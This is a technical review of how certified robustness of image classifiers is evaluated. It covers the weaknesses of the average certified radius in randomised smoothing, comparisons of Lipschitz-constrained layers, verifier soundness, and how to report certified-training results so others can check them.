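Many papers on smoothing summarise a classifier by its average certified radius (ACR), the mean certified radius over the test set, with a radius of zero for any image not classified correctly. The ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so a percentage point gained at a large radius offsets one lost at a small radius.

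Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers on randomised smoothing from major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten customised the model and claimed state-of-the-art results. Eight of the ten used average certified radius (ACR), and seven of those eight made the claim without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

ACR depends strongly on the noise level σ. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reports that, for plain training on noisy images, ACR rises with σ and starts to fall somewhere between 0.5 and 1. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern for plain training on CIFAR-10 (0.486, 0.562 and 0.534 at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1), but ACR was still rising at σ = 1 for all the later methods they tested. A comparison at only one noise level can therefore favour one method over another.

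### A constant classifier with an unlimited score

Sun and colleagues prove that a classifier that always gives the same answer can have an arbitrarily high ACR. In a data set with K classes, a classifier that always predicts the most common class is right on at least 1/K of the images. Noise never changes its answer, so each of these images gets the maximum radius, σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)), where N is the number of noisy copies. The average over the whole data set is at least 1/K of that radius. The maximum radius grows without limit as N increases, so the average exceeds any target M when N > log α / log Φ(MK/σ). The printed proof has this fraction upside down.

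In practice, using more copies cannot give the constant classifier a high ACR. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1 and 100,000 copies, its ACR is 0.38, below the 0.534 from plain training, and reaching an ACR of 1 would take about 10²⁴ copies per image. Raising σ works much better because the constant classifier's prediction does not depend on the noise. At σ = 3, its ACR would be 1.14, higher than any CIFAR-10 result in the paper.

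An example from the same paper shows that the number of noisy copies can change a ranking. It compares two classifiers on a balanced two-class data set with σ = 1. One always predicts the same class, and the other is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image.

| Copies per image | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, 90% classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

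With more than 200 copies, the constant classifier always has the higher average certified radius (ACR). At the standard 100,000 copies, its ACR is about 1.9, while the other classifier's can never exceed 1.28. Yet the constant classifier is wrong on half of the images, while the other is right on all of them, with a certified radius of up to 1.28.

### Why easy images dominate

The radius grows fastest when the base classifier is almost always right. Its rate of increase with respect to p is σ/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the standard normal density. The rate is 2.5σ at p = 0.5 and about 297σ at p = 0.999. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds about 0.7σ to its radius, roughly as much as raising p from 0.5 to 0.76 on a hard one. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.4 adds nothing, because the image still has no certificate.

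On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, CAT-RS had the highest average certified radius (ACR) of the earlier methods. It uses different losses for easy and hard images.

| Training method | ACR | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noisy training | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

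Sun and colleagues built the method in the last row to show that neglecting hard images is enough for a high score. After a warm-up, they discard the training images that the network rarely classifies correctly under noise, which leaves 58% of the data at σ = 1. They show the network the easiest remaining images more often. They also replace each noise sample with the nearest one of equal length that causes an error, because random noise rarely causes errors on easy images.

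On CIFAR-10, the paper reports the highest ACR at all three noise levels. The lead at σ = 0.25 depends on a lucky run. The reported ACR was 0.564, against 0.562 for CAT-RS, but the average over three seeds was 0.561. The lead at σ = 0.5 is also small (0.759 on average against 0.757), and changing the epoch at which the method discarded images moved the score between 0.738 and 0.760. At σ = 1 the lead is clear, at 0.843 on average against 0.815. On ImageNet, the method fell short of the best earlier method at every noise level, achieving between 85% and 97% of its gain over plain training.

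These experiments show that a network can reach a high ACR without doing well on all images, but not that discarding hard images always hurts the rest of the curve. When Sun and colleagues used discarding alone at σ = 0.25, clean accuracy fell from 81.3% to 81.2%, while certified accuracy rose at radii 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. At σ = 0.5, whether discarding alone lowered clean accuracy depends on the baseline. It gave 68.4%, compared with 68.7% for plain training in the main results but 65.7% in the table on individual components.

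The later methods have also made real progress at large radii. With σ = 1, certified accuracy at radius 2.0 rose from 6.0% with plain training to 19.3% with CAT-RS. Users would prefer CAT-RS if they need such radii, but not if they need high clean accuracy. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this progress but want researchers to stop using ACR.

### What could replace the average

When papers use the same number of noisy copies and the same α, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing them by the upper envelope, which is the best certified accuracy over all noise levels at each radius. The envelope shows at which radii one method beats another, which a single average does not show. Authors should still publish the curve for each σ, since only these curves describe classifiers that someone could use.

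For comparisons across sampling budgets, they recommend reporting the distribution of p over the test images, estimated from about 100,000 copies of each image. Readers can then calculate certified accuracy for any smaller budget without running the network. For example, a user who can process only 100 copies per image, accepts α = 0.01 and wants a radius of 0.5 with σ = 1 needs p to be at least 0.81. The network of Sun and colleagues meets this threshold on 31.6% of the images, which is therefore its expected certified accuracy, compared with 36.5% under the standard budget.

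One classifier is better than another under every budget if, for each threshold between 0.5 and 1, more of its images have p above the threshold. Often neither classifier meets this condition. At σ = 0.5, CAT-RS is better than SmoothMix, another recent method, but plain training beats all the others at thresholds up to about 0.65. The rule also applies only to classifiers with the same σ, because doubling σ doubles the radius for a given p.

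### Lipschitz-constrained networks

The Lipschitz constant of a network is the smallest L for which the distance between two outputs is never more than L times the distance between the inputs. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. The difference between two class scores then changes by at most √2 times the size of the perturbation. An image is certified at radius ε if the score of the true class exceeds every other score by more than √2 · ε. For instance, a lead of 0.3 certifies a radius of 0.21. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) covers ten years of work on such networks.

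It is difficult to keep each layer's Lipschitz constant at 1 without making the network too rigid to learn. Many designs use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every input. Researchers have found several ways to build orthogonal or nearly orthogonal convolutional layers, and they compare these methods mostly by certified accuracy at radius 36/255.

The comparison in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced the CPL layer, has a familiar problem. It combines reruns of two competing methods with copied figures for an improved version of one of them, whose code was not yet public. *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (2021) gives a spread with each result, which makes its comparisons easier to judge. In one experiment, the Cayley layer's certified accuracy was 38.67 ± 0.23%, against 36.92 ± 0.30% for the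 older BCOP layer. Lowering the limit on the Lipschitz constant to 0.85 raised the Cayley result to 41.97%, a larger gain than switching from BCOP to Cayley.

### Seven layer types with equal computing time

In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) tested seven types of layer with the same architecture, loss function and optimiser. They trained each for the same time on one A100 graphics processor (2, 10 or 24 hours) instead of the same number of epochs, so slower layers got fewer passes over the data. They trained networks in four sizes, from about 1.5 million to 100 million parameters, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs.

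For each combination of layer, size and data set, they tried 16 random settings of the learning rate and weight penalty and chose the one with the highest certified accuracy on a held-out tenth of the training images. Held-out tuning takes little extra time here, since checking a certificate requires only one run of the network.

The table compares their CIFAR-10 results with the published figures for the same layers, which Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) collected in *LipNeXt*. The last column gives the best result among the four sizes after 24 hours of training.

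| Layer | Parameters, published network | Certified accuracy at 36/255, published | Certified accuracy at 36/255, equal time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLL | 236 million | 64.8% | 62.8% |
| CPL | 236 million | 64.4% | 65.2% |
| LOT | 18 million | 64.3% | 64.6% |
| AOL | 136 million | 64.0% | 61.5% |
| SOC | 27 million | 62.6% | 66.3% |
| Cayley | 21 million | 61.4% | 61.1% |

SOC moves from fifth place to first, and SLL from first to fourth. The published SLL network has almost nine times as many parameters as the published SOC network, so its small lead was weak evidence that its layers were better. The loss function may also have contributed to SOC's rise. Prach and colleagues took it from the paper that introduced AOL, which two of them, Prach and Lampert, had written, but AOL itself did poorly on CIFAR-10.

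The ranking also varies between data sets. SOC is best on CIFAR-100 with 34.9%, LOT on Tiny ImageNet with 21.9%, and CPL on Imagenette with 82.4%. Prach and colleagues recommend CPL overall because it combines high accuracy with low memory use and short training times, and SOC for users with more computing power. They do not report variation across seeds in their main results, so SOC's lead of 1.1 points over CPL on CIFAR-10 is less certain than its lead of more than five points over Cayley.

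Giving each layer equal training time can also skew the comparison. A faster implementation or a different processor could change how many epochs each layer gets, and a longer limit might favour larger networks. Prach and colleagues checked whether the time limit put slow layers at a disadvantage and found no sign of it, since SOC and LOT are relatively slow but were among the best.

### Extra data and larger networks

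Newer results come from larger networks and more training images, for good reason. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* that certified robustness requires more of both than ordinary training. But a new layer is hard to evaluate when a paper introduces it alongside more data or a larger network.

Figures in *LipNeXt* show the size of the problem. BRONet, a 2025 network, has a certified accuracy of 70.6% on CIFAR-10 at 36/255. Adding training images generated by a diffusion model raises this to 78.3%. Seven types of layer, all trained with such images, ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. The extra data raised accuracy by 7.7 points, four times the gap between the best and worst layers. The order also changed, with Cayley, last in the table above, ahead of both SLL and LOT.

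The LipNeXt architecture avoids convolutions and moves information between neighbouring pixels by shifting some channels one position. Earlier methods usually compute an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained weights at every training step. LipNeXt instead multiplies the current matrix by one that is very nearly orthogonal and corrects the accumulated error once per epoch. This takes little computation, so the network can grow to two billion parameters.

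On CIFAR-10 without extra data, a LipNeXt with 64 million parameters reaches 71.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255, against 70.6% for BRONet with 68 million. With no repeated runs, a lead of 0.6 points is weak evidence. The leads of 2.0 points at 72/255 and 3.4 at 108/255 are more convincing. Quadrupling LipNeXt's size raised its certified accuracy at 36/255 to 73.2% but lowered it at both larger radii. With extra data, the smallest LipNeXt in the comparison has 256 million parameters, and its 0.9-point lead over BRONet may be due to size alone.

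The paper's conclusion also claims state-of-the-art results on ImageNet, but at radius 36/255 the lead is narrow if extra data are allowed. The largest LipNeXt has 41.2% certified accuracy without extra images, while BRONet, with only 86 million parameters, has 37.6% without them and 40.7% with them. At radius 1, LipNeXt's 22.4% is 8.2 points above the best earlier Lipschitz network listed, which has 51 million parameters. Widening LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy by 7.1 points on a 400-class subset of ImageNet, so much of the 8.2-point lead could come from size.

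Comparing networks by parameter count alone would be misleading, however, because LipNeXt trains unusually fast for its size. Its one-billion-parameter version takes 8.9 minutes per epoch on ImageNet, compared with 10.5 for BRONet. Without extra data, LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 40.3% at a radius of 36/255, compared with 37.6% for BRONet. This supports the claim that LipNeXt's design uses computing time more efficiently, although a full comparison would also need equal numbers of epochs and equal tuning.

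Cohen and colleagues had dealt with network size more directly in 2019. They compared smoothing with the method of Wong and colleagues twice, once with the same small network for both and once with a larger network for smoothing, which let readers see how much of smoothing's advantage depended on size. Smoothing did better at all but the smallest radii with the small network, and at every radius with the larger one.

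Smoothing also remains well ahead of LipNeXt on ImageNet at radius 1. The 2019 classifier has 37% certified accuracy and 57% clean accuracy, compared with 22.4% and 41.0% for LipNeXt. The gap of almost 15 points in certified accuracy is too large to be explained by the use of only 500 test images. But smoothing needs 100,000 runs of the network for each certificate, which has a small chance of being wrong, while LipNeXt needs one run and its guarantee involves no sampling.

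## What others need in order to check a certified result

An outsider can quickly check a certificate that takes one run to compute if the author has released the network. The author may need to release more, depending on what the outsider wants to know. Re-verifying a released network tests its certificates. Retraining from the stated configuration tests whether that configuration reliably produces such a network. Repeating the whole search tests whether the training method leads to such configurations when tuned with a given budget.

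| Check | Claim it tests | What the author has to release |
|---|---|---|
| Re-verifying | This network has certificates for these images | Weights, preprocessing, the verdict for each image, and the verifier's version, settings and time limit |
| Retraining | This configuration usually reaches this accuracy | Training code, every setting, data split, seeds, software versions, and the mean and spread over seeds |
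| Repeating the search | This method reaches this accuracy with this tuning budget | Search ranges, search program and seeds, selection rule, and every trial of every method compared, including failures |

### Re-verifying, retraining and repeating the search

Re-verifying a network can take longer than training it. Kaulen and colleagues' MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 each took less than an hour to train and about 131 hours to verify. But if the author lists the verdict for each image, others can check a sample instead. Suppose an outsider draws 300 of the certified images at random and confirms them all. If 1% of the certificates were false, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the share of false certificates is probably below 1%. At the average time per image, checking the sample would take about four hours. It should take less in practice, because the sample contains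 none of the undecided images that use up the whole time limit.

Anyone checking a randomised smoothing result has to draw fresh noise, so some images close to the threshold will switch between certified and not certified. Authors should therefore release, for each certificate, the count of noisy copies classified as the predicted class, as well as the noise level, the number of noisy copies drawn per image and the failure probability α.

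Retraining rarely gives the same network, even with the same seed. Kaulen and colleagues note that graphics processors do not perform every calculation in a fixed order, which can noticeably change the results. Anyone checking a result therefore needs to know how much results normally vary between training runs.

For example, they retrained Shi and colleagues' IBP configuration for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and reached 33.63% certified accuracy, using CROWN bounds. The published mean over five runs was 34.42%. With only five runs to estimate the mean and spread, a new run would land at least this far from the mean by chance roughly one time in eleven, so the rerun is weak evidence of a problem. It would look like a clear failure if compared only with the published best run, 34.97%, which is four standard deviations higher. Readers can work out that the evidence is weak only because Shi and colleagues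 published the mean and the spread.

An outsider who wants to repeat a search also needs the records of failed trials. If a method reaches 60% certified accuracy in half of its trials and 10% in the other half, a single trial yields 35% on average, and the best of three yields about 54%. An author who deletes the 10% runs from the log would report 60% for any number of trials.

### How a certificate can be wrong

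The mathematics behind a certificate may be right while the program that applies it contains a mistake. Suppose a layer computes −x for x between 1 and 3, so its output lies between −3 and −1. A program that does not swap the bounds when a weight is negative would give −1 as the lower bound and wrongly certify that the output never falls below −1.

Rounding can also invalidate a proof. Most networks run in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. In this format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 afterwards leaves 0. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic, or adds numbers in a different order, therefore analyses a slightly different function from the one the network computes. A carefully written verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

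Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that rounding errors can be exploited. They searched systematically for inputs that a trained network misclassifies even though a complete verifier had declared it robust there. These errors are tiny, so they should affect few test images unless someone looks for them. If authors release the certified margin for each image (the lower bound on the true class's lead), others can count how many margins are close enough to zero to put the certificate at risk.

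A mismatch in preprocessing can seriously distort a results table. Code for CIFAR-10 usually divides each colour value by a standard deviation of about 0.25 before the image enters the network. After this scaling, a radius of 8/255 becomes 32/255. If the programmer forgets this and gives the verifier 8/255, the proofs are valid but cover a radius of only 2/255 in the original image. Differences in normalisation made some of the figures that Gowal and colleagues quoted in 2018 hard to compare.

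Batch normalisation creates a similar risk when someone reloads a network. Mao and colleagues fix its means and standard deviations after training by computing them over the whole training set, while De Palma and colleagues compute them from both clean and attacked images. Anyone who loads the weights but recomputes these values differently gets a different function, to which the original certificates don't apply. The released file should therefore include the means and standard deviations.

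### Testing the verifiers

The easiest test is to look for contradictions. If an attack changes the classification of an image within the certified radius, the certificate is false. In all 30 results for certified training from Mao and colleagues, certified accuracy is below attack accuracy, as it should be, but these percentages would reveal only a large error. With 64.41% certified accuracy and 67.69% attack accuracy, for example, dozens of images could be both "certified" and successfully attacked. A list of the certification and attack results for each image would reveal even one such contradiction.

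Another option is to run two verifiers. Mao and colleagues' two complete verifiers disagreed on a few images, but this does not necessarily mean either made an error, since one may have run out of time. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the two verifiers are based on the same principles, as Mao and colleagues point out, and so could share a mistake.

A stronger test uses problems with known answers. In 2024 Zhou and colleagues trained networks with planted counterexamples that are hard to find with ordinary attacks. If a verifier certifies robustness for an input that has a planted counterexample, it must be wrong. The researchers found bugs in established verifiers this way.

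The main public comparison of verifiers is the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Participants have to supply scripts that install their tool, prepare it for a problem and run it. Those who propose benchmarks supply networks in ONNX, a common file format, the property to prove in another format called VNN-LIB, and a program that generates the individual problems from a seed.

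*VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced procedures similar to those of recent years. Benchmarks were due on 8 May and final tool scripts on 30 June, so participants had more than seven weeks to adapt their tools to the benchmarks. Kaulen (2025) reports in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks the year before. The organisers ran the tools on hardware of equal cost, and the teams had to fix all settings before the final problems became public. The competition thus separates the tuning of verifiers from their evaluation, but most papers on certified training have not done the same for their networks.

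The competition's scoring also discourages false claims. Under rules from recent editions, a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. Guessing raises a tool's expected score only if it guesses right more than 15 times in 16. Organisers can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such simple check for a proof, so a false proof may go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample.

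SV-COMP, a competition for programs that verify ordinary software, partly addresses this problem. Its tools must produce witnesses, which are records of the evidence for a result, where the format supports them. Other programs then try to validate the witnesses. For a neural network, a witness could list every case in a branch-and-bound proof with the bound that settled it. A small, simple program could then check the proof without repeating the search.

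### What CTBench and CTRAIN provide

Mao and colleagues released the code of CTBENCH and the trained networks behind their main results, so others can re-verify these networks. Their paper also lists the settings chosen for each method, so others can retrain the networks. The search for those settings is harder to repeat. The stated values for the gradient scale in TAPS and STAPS are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8, but the chosen value at 2/255 is 5 for both, so an outsider who followed the stated grid could not have found these configurations. The search also relied on the researchers' judgment, which no released program can reproduce.

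The search is the best documented part of CTRAIN. Kaulen and colleagues saved a fixed copy of the library they used, and they report the exact versions of the main software, the range of every setting and details of the search program, so an outsider could run the same kind of search again.

Kaulen and colleagues report their individual results less completely. They ran 3,600 trials in their searches for the four methods on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, ran the complete verifier on 110 of the resulting networks, and printed the settings of 35. Their reproducibility statement covers code, data and experimental setup but mentions neither trained networks nor a record of the trials. Outsiders would need the networks to check the certificates, and would need the record to find out how the fronts depend on the tuning budget.

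Publishing the record would take very little space. A table with one row of settings and scores per trial would take less than a megabyte for all 3,600 trials. Verdicts for 110 networks on 10,000 images each would take about one megabyte at one byte per verdict. CNN7 has more than ten million weights, which take about 40 megabytes to store, so the weights would take between 4 and 5 gigabytes for the 110 verified networks and about 150 gigabytes for all 3,600.

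### What conferences ask of authors

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has authors complete a checklist that appears with the paper. In the 2025 version, NeurIPS asks authors whether they have given the data splits and settings and explained how they chose the settings. It also asks for error bars or other information on statistical significance, and for the sources of variation these cover. Authors should also state the hardware and running time of each experiment, and whether the whole project needed more computing than the reported experiments, for instance because of failed runs.

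Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason. The instructions accept heavy computation, for example, as a reason for leaving out error bars, and this reason would apply most often in certified training.

Authors can also answer "yes" and still leave out information that others need to check a result. CTBENCH appeared at a different conference, ICML, but would do well on these questions. Mao and colleagues describe their settings and how they searched for them, report standard deviations over three seeds, and list training and verification times. A reader still can't tell how many configurations they tried for each method. The checklist also doesn't require authors to say whether they chose the settings on the test images, or whether they tuned older methods as much as their own. Authors can also correctly describe error bars that cover only the variation between seeds and leave out the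 chance variation from the search for settings.

Certified training results would be easier to check if researchers also reported how many configurations they trained for each method, including those they abandoned, and which images they used to choose among them. They could also state whether they reran each baseline or copied its result and, for copied results, which verifier and time limit were used.

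### Recommendations from outside the benchmark literature

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that papers give too little information to someone choosing a defence for a real system. They recommend comparing methods by the hardware they need, their running time and how far the work can run in parallel. Smoothing, for example, needs many runs of the network, but these can be spread over any number of processors, and each processor needs only enough memory for the network itself.

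They regard VNN-COMP as proof that controlled comparisons of success rates and running times are possible, but note that it leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz-constrained networks. They also want experiments on several model sizes and a wider range of data sets. Authors should give context for a radius, because a radius of 2 around an image may contain no other image or the whole data set.

For software, Cullen and colleagues suggest following OpenDP, an open-source project whose contributors check both code and proofs before accepting them. OpenDP is for differential privacy, which protects individuals' data by adding noise to published statistics. Examining real implementations led researchers in that field to study rounding and floating-point problems that the theory had ignored.

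Most of this would make certified results easier to check. Their claim that interval bound propagation (IBP) needs a lot of time and memory is too broad, because it is true of tighter bounds and complete verification but not of plain IBP bounds. Their recommendations are also more about comparing certificates than comparing training methods, so they do not address how many configurations an author may try before reporting one. They accept the objection that even an imperfect certificate improves security, but fear that talk of guarantees will make users neglect other protection.

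### Who can afford a complete report

The most serious objection to fuller reporting is the computing it requires. Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge that fair evaluation takes so much computing that it could restrict the field to groups with large clusters. A small group with a good idea might then be unable to publish it, which might harm the field more than a few exaggerated gains would.

The easiest way to reduce verification time is to shorten the time limit, since a limit of 100 seconds mostly left the CIFAR-10 fronts unchanged. Kaulen and colleagues also recommend developing training methods whose networks are quick to verify. But changing the verifier can change which network scores higher. In the results of Mao and colleagues at 2/255, the MTL-IBP network is more than eight points ahead of the IBP network under complete verification and 31 points behind it under CROWN-IBP bounds.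 A standard that needs little compute would therefore have to keep complete verification with a short time limit, or it would measure something else.

Smaller networks also save time. CNN5 needed the least search time of the architectures Kaulen and colleagues tried, but its rankings may not carry over to larger networks. In CTBENCH, IBP was slightly ahead of MTL-IBP on MNIST at 0.3 with CNN5 and slightly behind it with CNN7. A small network is good enough for finding large differences and ruling out bad settings, but not for ranking methods within half a point of each other.

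Shared trial logs would probably help small groups most. If a benchmark's developers publish every trial for the existing methods, researchers who propose a new method only have to run the search for their own. In a comparison with four older methods, this saves about four fifths of the compute. The researchers would have to use the same data split, verifier and time limit, and comparable hardware. If the logged trials were tuned on test images, later comparisons that used them would have the same bias. Someone would also have to maintain the logs, since a fault in the shared code could affect every later comparison.

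Some of the most useful information takes no extra computation to report. An author who has run three seeds can report all three, and one who has tried forty configurations can publish the list. A limited computing budget is a good reason to run few trials, but authors should still disclose how many they ran.

### An example of a complete report

In the example below, methods A and B and all their results are invented. A is the new method, and B is an older method that the authors retuned. The computing time is estimated from the times Kaulen and colleagues measured for MTL-IBP.

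| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | With 40 trials, A reaches higher certified accuracy than B |
| Setting | CNN7 on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ radius 2/255 before normalisation |
| Data | 45,000 training and 5,000 validation images in a fixed split; all 10,000 test images, used once |
| Search | Three independent random searches per method, 40 trials each, with published ranges |
| Failed trials | 11 of 120 for A and 2 of 120 for B, all in the log |
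| Selection rule | Highest certified accuracy on validation images among the five best candidates under fast bounds, with clean accuracy of at least 75% |
| Final training | The winner of each search, retrained on all 50,000 images with three seeds |
| Verification | One named version of a complete verifier, 100 seconds per image, same processor for both methods |
| Checks | No attack succeeded on a certified image; a second verifier confirmed 300 randomly drawn certificates |
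| Computing time | About 450 processor-hours per method, including failed trials |
| Released files | All 18 final networks, verdicts and margins for each image, code, seeds, data split and all 240 trials |

The authors report the certified accuracy of every final network:

| Method | Search 1 | Search 2 | Search 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63.1, 63.5, 62.9% | 62.4, 62.8, 62.6% | 63.3, 63.0, 63.6% | 63.0% |
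| B | 62.0, 62.5, 62.1% | 62.7, 62.3, 62.8% | 61.7, 62.2, 61.9% | 62.2% |

Mean clean accuracy is 78.9% for A and 79.0% for B, so A did not gain its lead by giving up clean accuracy. The lead in certified accuracy is 0.78 points before rounding. Treating the nine networks of each method as independent would give a standard error of 0.18 points, and the result would look conclusive. But networks from the same search are not independent, because a lucky or unlucky search affects all of them. Using the mean of each search as one measurement gives a standard error of 0.29 points and a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 1.58 points.

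The log also allows the authors to show the expected best validation score for smaller budgets:

| Trials | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.6% | 60.9% |
| 10 | 61.3% | 61.4% |
| 40 | 63.2% | 62.4% |

They conclude that A is probably better than B after 40 trials, although three searches are too few to be sure. They also conclude that a user who can run only five trials should choose B.
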